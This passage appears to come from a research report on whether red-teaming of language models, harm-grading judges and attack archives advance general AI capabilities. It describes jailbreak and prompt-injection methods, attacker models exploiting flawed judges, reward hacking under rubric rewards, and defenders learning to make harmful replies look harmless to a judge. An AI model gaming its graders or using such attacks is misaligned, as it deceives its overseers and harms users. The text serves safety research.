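Stable-GFlowNet is the exception, a safety project that added something new to a general-purpose tool. Kwon and colleagues developed their pairwise objective to fix a fault in red-teaming, then tested it on generating molecules and on a standard grid problem. In the molecule task, it converged faster than the usual GFlowNet objective and two other variants. They present this as evidence that the method could extend to other domains. The tests were small and did not involve general reasoning, so they don't establish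 a capability gain in language models, but spillover from this part of the pipeline would start with additions like this one.

### General-purpose and safety-specific parts

The bonus formula, the gate and the grid algorithm each work for any task with a score and some measure of similarity. Even so, publishing them in their present form probably wouldn't advance general capabilities. Capability teams already have novelty bonuses, and both maths papers have their own way of keeping novelty from outweighing correctness, so these teams would learn little from a description of CoFiBreak's gate.

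A new way of making training more varied deserves more caution, especially if it needs few extra resources and doesn't reduce success. Narrowing is a known obstacle in reasoning research, so capability teams could immediately use a better remedy from any field. Among the red-teaming methods here, the pairwise GFlowNet objective comes closest to this. Its value for reasoning hasn't been tested, and a safety team that tested it would be doing capability research.

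The measure of similarity falls somewhere in between. Removing the goal from an embedding is a general technique, and researchers could use it to remove the subject of a maths problem and try to compare methods of solution. But embeddings failed in Dai and colleagues' first attempt, which suggests that this would not work well for long chains of reasoning. The technique works well enough to be useful for short attack messages, so an improvement tuned to those messages probably wouldn't carry over to long chains of reasoning.

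The content of these general forms is specific to safety: the topics and styles on the two axes of Rainbow Teaming's grid, and the list of strategies that CoFiBreak's judge checks for. This content would not help a model with algebra, but it can help an attacker, particularly alongside results showing which strategies work best on which model.

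## Judge models that grade harm

An attacker learns whatever its judge rewards, so a team that wants better attacks needs a better judge. Capability teams also want better judges for tasks like medical advice, where no program can check the answer. Many of them now use rubric rewards, in which a language model scores a reply against a written list of criteria. If that method spread from safety research into general training, it would be a case of spillover, which neither the attacker nor the diversity rewards have clearly produced.

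### Three kinds of judge

| | Harm classifier | Rubric judge | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A conversation | A conversation and written criteria | A reply or action, and the result to look for |
| Output | The probability of harm, often for each category | A yes, a no or a score for each criterion | Pass or fail |
| Reward | The probability, or 1 if it passes a threshold | A weighted sum of the answers | 1 or 0 |
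| What it needs before it can grade ordinary work | New labelled examples and more training | New criteria | Usually a new program |

A harm classifier learns from examples labelled as harmful or harmless. Llama Guard and WildGuard are two well-known open classifiers. Aegis, a similar system, covers 13 categories of risk, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges. Such a classifier learns its categories in training, so it can't grade an algebra lesson. It may also miss some kinds of attack. Padmakumar and colleagues expected such classifiers to miss goals like data theft, so they used rubrics instead.

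A rubric judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the criteria along with the conversation. OpenAI used one to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests politely and answer harmless ones, as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They broke the company's policy into short statements, such as that the reply contains a brief apology or that it criticises the user. The judge estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

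R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φᵢ is the probability for statement i, wᵢ is its weight, and R_helpful is the score from an ordinary reward model that learned only from people's views of what is helpful. If the judge is 90% sure that a reply criticises the user, and that statement has a weight of −2, the reply loses 1.8 points. This puts a safety grader inside the reward for a general chatbot. To grade physics answers the same way, a team would replace the statement about criticism with one about, say, correct units, and fit new weights.

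The method needs little labelled data. Mu and colleagues tuned their prompts on 518 hand-labelled replies. But it needs a capable model, since the judge's average accuracy rose from 44% with their smallest model to 94% with their largest. Much of a rubric judge's quality therefore comes from general capability work.

Among judges, the weights of a harm classifier are the most specific to safety, and the rubric method is the most general. An individual rubric can still be as narrow as any classifier, as a list of rules for polite refusals is. Programs used as judges range from the PIN check, which has no ordinary use, to format checks that can reward ordinary instruction-following unchanged.

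Classifiers that read a policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, fall between the first two columns of the table. They specialise in safety but take the rules as input, so someone could give one a policy about essay structure. To test whether safety training made such a model a better general judge, a team could compare it with its base model on pairs of ordinary replies that people have ranked.

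### How GPT-Red's attacks are scored

For instruction conflicts, Wallace and colleagues mostly use programs to grade the attacker and defender, and one's gain is often the other's loss. For jailbreaks, they use a rubric that measures how close the defender's reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. The attacker tries to raise this score, and the defender tries to lower it by refusing or answering safely.

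A graded score lets the attacker learn before it fully succeeds. If four attempts score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, GRPO's formula gives them advantages of −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. A pass-or-fail judge would fail all four, and the attacker would learn nothing from them.

To grade ordinary work this way, only the rubric has to change, so that it describes an excellent answer instead of a maximally harmful one. The scoring method is therefore fully general under the substitution test. The text of the rubrics is specific to harm, though, and publishing a detailed description of a maximally harmful answer could itself be dangerous.

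The rubric needs to be combined with two filters. The first rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the target to translate it or change it in some other superficial way, because the reply might score as very harmful even though the user learned nothing new. The second rejects messages that don't look like part of a plausible conversation. For some attacks through images, if the attacker replaces an image that the target needs for its task, the new image must also keep the original's facts and figures. Otherwise, the attacker could make the target fail just by removing the information.

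Parts of these filters would be useful in other kinds of self-play. A model that writes maths problems for another model could make them too easy by including the answer, much as an attacker can include the harmful text in its prompt. The rule that a task must leave something for the other model to do applies in both cases, although the definition of harmful material is specific to safety.

A verifiable reward uses a program instead of a judge model's opinion, but attackers can exploit the program too if it implements the rule poorly. In one of GPT-Red's training environments, the system message banned Unicode symbols and pictograms, and a program checked for them. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program wrongly counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this.

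### When successes are rare

When Wallace and colleagues replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, the judge recorded one success, which a person reviewed and found to be false. When real successes are rare, most or all of the successes a judge records tend to be false, even if the judge is good.

Suppose an attacker makes 1,000 attempts, 20 of which succeed. The judge correctly passes 95% of successes (its sensitivity) and wrongly passes 5% of failures (its false-positive rate). It therefore rewards 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures. Only 19 of the 68 rewarded attacks, or 28%, are real successes.

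The same judge gives very different results as the number of real successes changes:

| Real successes in 1,000 attempts | Real successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewarded attacks that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 5 | about 5 | about 50 | 9% |

A judge that works well with a weak target can therefore become nearly useless as the target improves. In the middle row, the team would have to cut the false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.2% for 90% of the rewarded attacks to be real. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would hardly help, because it would add only one real success.

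The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a similar proportion in practice. People rated 6,642 replies that the automatic judge StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, and they agreed with it in 1,437 cases, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% next to that count and 22% next to the harmless replies. These percentages appear to be swapped, because the paper also says that there were fewer replies at each higher level of harm.) The raters were not especially strict, since they counted a reply as harmful if the target was trying to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

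### Training against a flawed judge

Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse. In the example with 20 real successes, the average attack earns a reward of 0.068, because the judge gives 68 rewards for 1,000 attempts. Suppose the attacker finds a type of message that makes the target write alarming but harmless replies, and the judge passes half of them. These messages never work, but they earn 0.5 on average, over seven times as much, so training will make them more common. The judge's 5% false-positive rate was measured on the earlier attacks, so it no longer applies.

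An attacker can benefit from a judge's mistakes without any training if it tries often enough. Best-of-N, one of the methods in the audit, makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts at the same request and keeps the one that a judge scores as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate of the methods tested, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each method's rate by the share of its recorded successes that people had confirmed.

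The audit also tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier, on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On average, they did only slightly better than chance. This result probably understates how accurate they are in general. StrongREJECT had flagged every reply in the set as harmful, so all the harmless ones were replies that one judge had already misclassified. An ordinary set would include many plain refusals, which are much easier to classify.

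But the flagged replies matter in training, because an attacker earns reward only for those. Using several judges did not solve the problem on these replies. For some harmful behaviours, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still mostly wrong. They seem to share blind spots, so an attacker that finds one of these will fool the whole panel.

Judges also miss harmful replies. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) report in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the replies raised one judge's rate of missed harm by up to 0.24. When they altered the replies to deceive the judges, some judges classified every harmful reply as safe. Joint training with such a judge would reward a defender for making its harmful replies look harmless. The attack success rate could then be low because the defender had become better at fooling the judge, even if it had not become safer.

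### Better judges improve ordinary training

The same problems arise with judges that grade things other than harm. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the tricks that models learn when a rubric judge grades their open-ended answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper unrelated to red-teaming, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured the extent of such exploitation.

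In one study, Qwen2.5-7B was trained to answer medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models served as a reference panel. Before this training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited Qwen2.5-7B on 10.3% of all the medical criteria, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated how many of them all three reference models rejected:

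| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two-thirds of the model's apparent learning was false. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the reply only implied, or accepted something on the same topic in place of the exact claim. A judge of jailbreaks could easily make these mistakes too, for example by passing a reply that names the steps of a crime without explaining any of them.

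Better judging also apparently produced a better medical model. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. The settings were otherwise the same, but there was only one run with each judge, and the better judge was a stronger model, not the same model with a defence added. Still, this is good evidence that if a red-teaming team finds a cheap way to make judges harder to fool, capability teams can use it too.

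Those teams are already working on this kind of reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a way to reduce it, and grades the trained model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A constant gap between the two scores might only mean that one judge grades more leniently, but a gap that widens during training means the model is learning to exploit the training judge. A red-teaming team could run the same check on the target model's replies.

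Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They compared how likely the model was to write a good answer with and without seeing the rubric. The gap narrowed as the model learned the rubric's criteria. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped narrowing around the time real progress stopped, even though the reward kept rising. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds a test environment in which researchers deliberately bias the judge and observe how the model learns to exploit that bias.

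A more accurate judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the stronger judge, reference models that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while those without a rubric preferred the original one. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Many criteria gave credit just for including something, so longer answers with more claims scored well. A red-teaming rubric has the same weakness if it covers whether a reply contains instructions but not whether they are correct.

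### Where rubric rewards came from

Safety researchers were early to use written rules as a source of reward for language models. In 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow project used more than 14,000 human-annotated conversations to train a reward model to detect when a chatbot had broken a rule. That same year, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model compares replies according to written principles and its choices become training data for a reward model. Mu and colleagues, who cite both as forerunners, did not use a separate reward model for rules and instead put the judge's answers directly into the reinforcement-learning reward, a difference that *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also notes. They also made the rules much more specific, because a principle such as choosing the less harmful reply leaves the judge to decide what "harmful" means.

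Also in 2024, Beutel and colleagues went further by using a separate criterion for each red-teaming goal, citing Mu and colleagues as a source for the idea.

The best-known general version came in 2025, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, also at Scale AI, published *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each medical or scientific question, a language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. One version of the reward is

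r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the reply meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a question has an essential criterion with a weight of 1, an important one with 0.7 and an optional one with 0.3. A reply that meets all but the important one earns 1.3 / 2, or 0.65. If the only criterion is that the answer must be correct, and a program can check it, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward.

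The approach is very close to Mu and colleagues' and even closer to Beutel and colleagues' criteria for each goal, but Gunjal and colleagues cite neither paper, nor Constitutional AI. They trace rubrics mainly to benchmarks that use them to grade answers, especially HealthBench, and mention work on checklists for safety as a parallel development.

Shan and Shao (2026) give a different account in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They credit Constitutional AI with pioneering the use of written principles to guide AI feedback, mention rule-based rewards as a later demonstration, and place both in the same family as *Rubrics as Rewards*. In their scheme, a constitution is a set of criteria for every prompt, and a rubric is a set for one prompt. Their account shows that the methods are alike and that the safety work came first, but not that the later researchers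 got the idea from that work, since a survey can group methods that people invented independently.

One plausible indirect route is through OpenAI's HealthBench, because two of its authors, Andrea Vallone and Alex Beutel, had also worked on rule-based rewards. They may have brought the practice of breaking a judgment into small written criteria from safety training to medical evaluation, where Gunjal and colleagues picked it up. But teachers and examiners have long marked work with rubrics, so HealthBench's designers didn't need a safety project to get the idea.

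The method seems to improve capabilities. The best version of *Rubrics as Rewards* scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training with a judge that simply scored each reply from 1 to 10, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The HealthBench figure needs some caution because the judge in both training and testing was GPT-4o-mini, which Mahmoud and colleagues later chose as their easily exploited judge. The GPQA result is smaller but more convincing, since a model can't raise its score on multiple-choice questions by exploiting the judge.

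A smaller experiment on HealthBench separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer:

| What the judge or the rubric writer could see | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither a rubric nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer only | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric added about 8 points when there was no reference answer and about 4 when there was one. In the main experiments, criteria written for each question worked better than a fixed list of general criteria for all questions. The most effective criteria were thus the detailed, goal-specific kind that Mu and colleagues and Beutel and colleagues had used for safety, rather than a short list of universal principles like the one in Constitutional AI.

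Other researchers have since applied rubrics in areas that already had verifiable rewards. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes one project that did better by combining the two kinds of reward than by using either alone, and another that used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning even when the final answer was right. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) directly reuses criteria from the constitution that Anthropic has published for its Claude models, turning them into reward terms with adjustable weights. This brings a safety document into general reward design, though the aim is still to control a model's behaviour rather than to make it more capable.

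Rubric rewards are the best candidate for spillover from harm-grading judge models to general capabilities. Safety teams published the main ingredients first, and general training now uses a very similar method to good effect, but it is unproven that the first led to the second. Even if it did, the safety work may only have made the method arrive sooner, because capability teams badly needed a reward for tasks without checkable answers and already had language models that could grade them.

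Grading replies with a judge model is now a public and widely used method, so another paper that applies it to harmful replies would add little to general capabilities. A new way to stop models from exploiting their judges is more likely to advance them, because any laboratory that trains on rubric rewards could use it immediately. Red-teamers have a strong reason to look for one, since their attacker models are trained to find weaknesses.

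## Archives of successful attacks

Attacks themselves have little use in ordinary training, so whether an archive of them advances general AI capabilities depends mostly on what else it stores.

### The five fields of an entry

A full entry for the PIN attack has five fields: the goal (get the PIN), the context (the system message and any other input to the target), the attack, the target's response, and the judge's verdict.

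HarmBench is mainly a list of attack goals, and anyone who runs it has to supply the attacks. A list of goals has almost no use in ordinary training because it contains no solutions to learn from.

The context has the most in common with ordinary training data. The organisers of the 2025 prompt-injection competition used copies of real open-source projects and transcripts from real coding tools for its coding scenarios, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Without the attack, such a scenario is a coding task, but it would need a new judge, because the competition's judges checked whether the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user, not whether it wrote good code.

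The attack text has few uses beyond training a defender or another attacker and helping someone break into a deployed system.

Developers can learn what went wrong from the harmful replies in an archive of successful attacks, but those replies may contain dangerous instructions, and developers don't want the next model to imitate them. WildJailbreak, the training dataset released with *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), therefore pairs each harmful request with a refusal written by GPT-3.5 instead of a harmful reply. It pairs each harmless request with a helpful answer from the same model. These harmless pairs make up 49% of the dataset, and they are ordinary instruction-tuning data that anyone could use to train a chatbot.

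An archive that stores only one answer and one verdict for each attack may have recorded a fluke. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model answered each jailbreak prompt ten times. For nearly one in five prompts, the judge's scores for those ten answers ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

An archive is more useful if it also keeps failed attacks, because they are needed to calculate success rates and to give a judge counterexamples. Competitors made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648, so the success rate was 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

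### Three kinds of dataset

The best-known public datasets store different fields:

| | WildJailbreak | 2025 competition | IH-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Requests with suitable replies | Scenarios, attacks and verdicts | System messages, an empty slot for the attack, and checking programs |
| Size | About 262,000 pairs | 8,648 successful attacks in 41 scenarios | 19 types of rule, alone or in combinations of two to six, plus text-parsing tasks |
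| Collection | Language models wrote the requests and disguised many of them | 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes | A language model wrote the tasks, and researchers tested and reviewed them |
| Access | Public | Scenarios public, most attacks restricted | Public |

The jailbreak tactics in WildJailbreak come from real users. The researchers used GPT-4 to find about 105,000 examples in two large collections of chat logs, then grouped them into 5,700 kinds. A language model rewrote plain harmful requests using a random selection of these tactics, and did the same to harmless requests to prevent over-refusal.

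The competition's organisers gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The British and American government AI institutes received everything. The public received 95 attacks that had worked on a Qwen model and on none of the closed models. The organisers also selected 2,679 successful attacks as a benchmark, which they offer to run on request.

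Guo and colleagues released IH-Challenge with goals, contexts and judges but no attacks, since their attacker writes those during training. They deliberately kept the underlying tasks easy, such as including a certain word or writing valid JSON (a common data format), so that the difficulty would come from the conflict between instructions. A model that can already do these tasks when nobody interferes therefore has little to learn from the dataset.

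### Adding harmful requests to a general training mix

Researchers can test how safety data affects general capabilities by training models with and without it in a general instruction-tuning mix and comparing them on general benchmarks. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, described safety as "orthogonal" to the rest of its training data, meaning that the two had largely separate effects.

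The WildJailbreak experiments give more detail. The researchers started with a general mix of 300,000 examples, removed the refusals, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on it. They then trained other copies with safety data added:

| Training data | Attack success on HarmBench requests | Refusals of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks | MT-Bench (conversation) | AlpacaEval (win rate on general instructions) |
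|---|---|---|---|---|
| General mix only | 59.1% | 0.8% | 5.84 | 75.9% |
| With older public safety data | 66.0% | 0.4% | 6.10 | 70.4% |
| With WildJailbreak, harmful requests only | 5.7% | 54.4% | 6.06 | 73.9% |
| With all four parts of WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 1.6% | 6.29 | 74.6% |

The HarmBench requests here don't use jailbreaks. The safety data greatly changed the model's refusals. On the two general benchmarks, with all of WildJailbreak, the model's MT-Bench score rose by 7.7% and its AlpacaEval score fell by 1.7%.

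The MT-Bench gain probably has little to do with resisting attacks, because it also appeared with the older safety data, which left the model answering more harmful requests than before. A simpler explanation is that these models all trained on more conversations. A copy trained on 200,000 extra ordinary conversations would have tested this, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) shows how much a control can matter when measuring whether safety work also improves capabilities. It filters a Tülu training mix to remove examples that weaken safety. A small Qwen model trained on the filtered mix was easier to protect, with the success rate of one standard attack falling from 48% to 37%. Its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, also rose from 37.2 to 46.1. Nearly all of that gain was unrelated to safety, since a copy trained on a mix with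 examples removed at random scored 45.2.

Small score differences can also be noise. When the Tülu team trained its 70-billion-parameter model three times with different random seeds, the average score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. A gain or loss of a point or two from a single training run is therefore only weak evidence of spillover or of damage from safety training.

### Instruction conflicts and ordinary reliability

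Instruction-conflict data such as IH-Challenge seems more likely to have a general benefit than jailbreak data such as WildJailbreak, because companies want chatbots and agents that follow their instructions reliably. If so, IH-Challenge could improve a product even for customers who face no attacks, while WildJailbreak would mostly change what the product refuses.

Guo and colleagues' results only partly support this. After training on IH-Challenge, GPT-5-Mini scored the same as before on GPQA-Diamond and one point higher on competition mathematics. But in ordinary conversations, its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users like its style also fell. These losses occurred even though the training included a small set of ordinary tasks, such as writing and tool use, intended to prevent them.

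One result that does look like better instruction-following is the model's rise from 92% to 96% on System IFEval, which is based on IFEval. But Guo and colleagues list this test among those for conflict between the system message and the user. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that the usual tests of instruction-following weren't designed to measure such conflicts. A model can get better at choosing between two instructions without getting better at carrying out either, so a team needs a separate score for each skill.

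In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, an NVIDIA study, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) distinguish goals, such as summarising a paper, from constraints, such as using exactly three bullet points. They found that IH-Challenge and HieraSuite, a similar dataset from NVIDIA, contain conflicts that involve constraints but none between two goals. To fill this gap, they wrote 9,544 examples in which the system message and the user each ask the model to process the other's text. For example, the system message might ask the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. A program computes both possible answers, and the model learns to prefer the one the system message asked for. The examples contain no harmful requests.

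Their main measure is

conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score without one

A model that scores 60% with a conflict and 80% without has a resistance of 75%. Dividing the first score by the second removes much of the effect of general ability, which helps with the correlation test. But resistance also rises if the model gets worse at the ordinary task. If the score without a conflict drops to 70%, resistance rises to 86%, although the model handles conflicts no better than before. Interpreting resistance therefore also requires the scores without a conflict.

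Training raised average resistance by 34.3 percentage points for a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 19.4 points for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. On eight sets of tasks without conflicts, including IFEval, mathematics and science questions, the average score rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. Adding the new examples to part of HieraSuite also improved resistance, by 18.0 and 10.5 points over HieraSuite alone, but the combined set was two and a half times as large, so some of that gain could come from the extra data. Average scores on the tasks without conflicts fell by 0.2 and 0.9 points.

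These figures show no consistent gain in ordinary ability, but one test case shows how conflict data could still improve a product. The models were asked to translate into Korean a French text that contained a question about a biology experiment. The original Qwen model answered the question, while the trained one translated it. Nobody was attacking the model, and any customer of a translation service would prefer the translation. Companies can't easily get this improvement through prompting alone, since *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites evidence that stating the order of priority in the prompt does little to help.

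Instruction-conflict data makes models more dependable when the text they read contains competing instructions, which happens often when agents work with email, web pages and code. This product gain is narrower than better instruction-following in general, but it might lead a developer to trust an agent with more work even though its general benchmark scores haven't changed.

Conflict data also changes refusals, so it differs less from harmful-request data than it first appears. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, the trained model's rate of unsafe behaviour was 0.7%, compared with 6.6% for the original model. Refusals depend heavily on which conflict tasks are included in training. Leaving out the tasks that punish needless refusals lowered the helpfulness score on safety-related conversations from 0.773 to 0.613.

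Current evidence suggests that publishing either kind of data would do little to advance general capabilities. The harmless parts, such as GPT-3.5's answers in WildJailbreak and the format rules in IH-Challenge, are the most likely to help, but developers already have plenty of similar material. Guo and colleagues mention an earlier project that made its conflict data from such material by adding contradictory messages to IFEval's instructions.

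### How archives age

An attack can stop working soon after someone discovers it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical developer that trains its system against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so an attacker gets only a few answers out of each one. Real developers may take much longer.

Many attacks never worked widely. When the competition's organisers replayed their 2,679 selected attacks against every model, 53% worked on the Qwen model and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. None of the attacks collected from Qwen worked on Opus. Some attacks failed even on the model they had originally worked on, since a model can respond differently to the same text. Newer versions of a model can also be much more resistant, with 45% of the attacks working on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

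The attacks people use also change over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) models this using votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks, and a different jailbreak dominates each period. Votes measure popularity rather than success, but a detector trained on last year's archive will probably face a different mix of attacks this year.

Finally, a model can overfit to an archive. Wallace and colleagues give this as a reason for training an attacker, because collections of human attacks are small enough for a model to learn their patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, but GPT-Red still sometimes succeeded when it wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, so a team that only replayed the archive would have missed these vulnerabilities.

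Some parts of an archive entry stay useful longer than others. The attack becomes outdated first, and the response and verdict describe a model that may no longer be in use. The goal, context and checking program last longer, which is why Wallace and colleagues could remove the human attacks and reuse the scenarios. IH-Challenge avoids much of this problem by storing only the longer-lasting parts.

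Scenarios also need replacing eventually. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) proposes treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index, with a basket of tasks that changes as real systems change. The competition's organisers plan similar quarterly updates based on new rounds of attacks.

### Training on the weaker half

Wallace and colleagues guard against overfitting partly by dividing GPT-Red's attacks by strength. They run each attack several times against a defender model and rank the attacks by average success rate. They then train GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and keep the stronger half for testing.

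With this split, the model has to resist attacks stronger than any it trained on. A random split would be easier to pass, because attacks of every strength would appear on both sides, often as near-copies. The team also held out some whole datasets and all of the agentic coding tasks. Across these tests, GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks, and 89% in the best case.

The ranking is meaningful only if each attack is tried enough times. If every attack really works half the time and the team tries each one four times, about 31% will succeed at least three times by luck alone, and another 31% at most once. The attacks that looked stronger would then tend to do worse when repeated, even against the same model. To avoid mistaking that drop for progress, a team should rerun the test attacks on the old model as well as the new one.

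Both halves also come from the same attacker, so the split can't measure how the model would handle an approach that GPT-Red never tries. Measuring that requires attacks from people or a different model. The strongest attacks might be the most useful for training, but they have to stay out of the training data for as long as they serve as a test.

The same split would work for mathematics, with easy problems for training and hard ones for testing. The idea is so simple that publishing it would not make much difference to capability teams.

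### Who could misuse an archive

An archive helps attackers most when it is new, because its attacks still work and someone else has already found them. Its usefulness also depends on which models the attacks succeeded against. The competition's benchmark includes only 44 attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, but these worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those 44 attacks are probably more dangerous than hundreds that succeeded against a weak model.

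An old archive is mainly useful to researchers, who can study which strategies worked, compare models and train judges. It can still do harm, because not every system gets patched. The developer of an open-weight model can't update the copies people have already downloaded, and companies may keep older models in service for years. When Wallace and colleagues replayed some of GPT-Red's attacks against earlier GPT-5 models, the attacks worked up to nearly twice as often as they did against later ones.

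An attacker can also adapt old attacks. In the competition, 63 successful attacks were minor variations on a single template, and together they covered 21 scenarios and nine models. For this reason, the organisers describe the template only in general terms.

Even a dataset without attacks carries some misuse risk if it includes a judge. Guo and colleagues reversed the scoring in IH-Challenge and used the same tasks to train an attacker, which gradually got better at beating their hardened model. Repeating this would take a model that will write attacks and enough computing power for a reinforcement-learning run, whereas using a file of fresh attacks requires neither.

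## What training on attacks does to the target model

A developer that trains its model on attacks wants the model to resist them and otherwise stay the same. Testing the model before and after this training could also reveal capability spillover, meaning improvement at anything other than resisting attacks, though most teams run these tests to look for damage. Published results mostly show unchanged knowledge and reasoning, some loss in following instructions, and a varying amount of over-refusal.

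### GPT-5.6

OpenAI included GPT-Red's attacks in the training of GPT-5.6, alongside ordinary tasks. Wallace and colleagues report gains on every robustness test they ran. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI's announcement and the rest from their paper:

| Test | GPT-5.6 | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections | One-sixth as many failures | The best production model of four months before |
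| A family of direct attacks that an early GPT-Red discovered | Resisted 95.9% | GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the 2025 competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | A higher rate for each model back to GPT-5.3 |
| Indirect attacks, datasets and coding tasks held out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89% | All did worse |

The figure of under 4% can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1, because the 4% is a share of attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 3.8% chance of success, 20 attempts at one scenario would succeed at least once 54% of the time. Real successes probably cluster in a few weak scenarios, so the true share of scenarios with a success would be lower, but it could still be far above 4%. The held-out scores may understate the model's robustness, because some of the test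 cases are ambiguous or wrongly labelled and even a perfectly robust model might not reach 100%.

Direct attacks now succeed much less often than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's August figures, GPT-Red's direct attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% against two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna.

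OpenAI says in its announcement that it tested frontier capabilities and over-refusal, and that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". Neither the announcement nor the paper includes scores for these tests, and OpenAI doesn't say what it compared GPT-5.6 with. A comparison with GPT-5.5 would mix the effect of training on attacks with everything else that changed between the two models. A full table of GPT-5.6's benchmark scores would have the same weakness.

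The robustness gains are hard to attribute for the same reason. OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement, so the model from four months earlier had probably trained on some of them. GPT-5.1 had not, but it is several releases older. To isolate the effect, OpenAI would need a control copy trained on the same tasks without the attacks. If general capabilities were still "unaffected" in that comparison, it would rule out a gain from the attacks as well as a loss.

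### Self-RedTeam

*Chasing Moving Targets*, the 2025 Self-RedTeam paper, is more useful here because it reports general benchmark scores for several versions of the same training. One model plays both attacker and defender, and each role reasons privately before writing anything the other can see.

The team started with 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. Acting as attacker, the model rewrites half of each kind, making harmful requests stealthier and harmless ones look suspicious. It then acts as defender and responds to all the requests, rewritten or not. A judge model, WildGuard, classifies whether each request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether it is a refusal. The defender is rewarded for harmless replies, for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker gets the opposite reward. The attacker can therefore win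 by provoking either a harmful reply or a needless refusal. A further reward discourages the attacker from changing a request's intent, and both roles are rewarded for following the required format.

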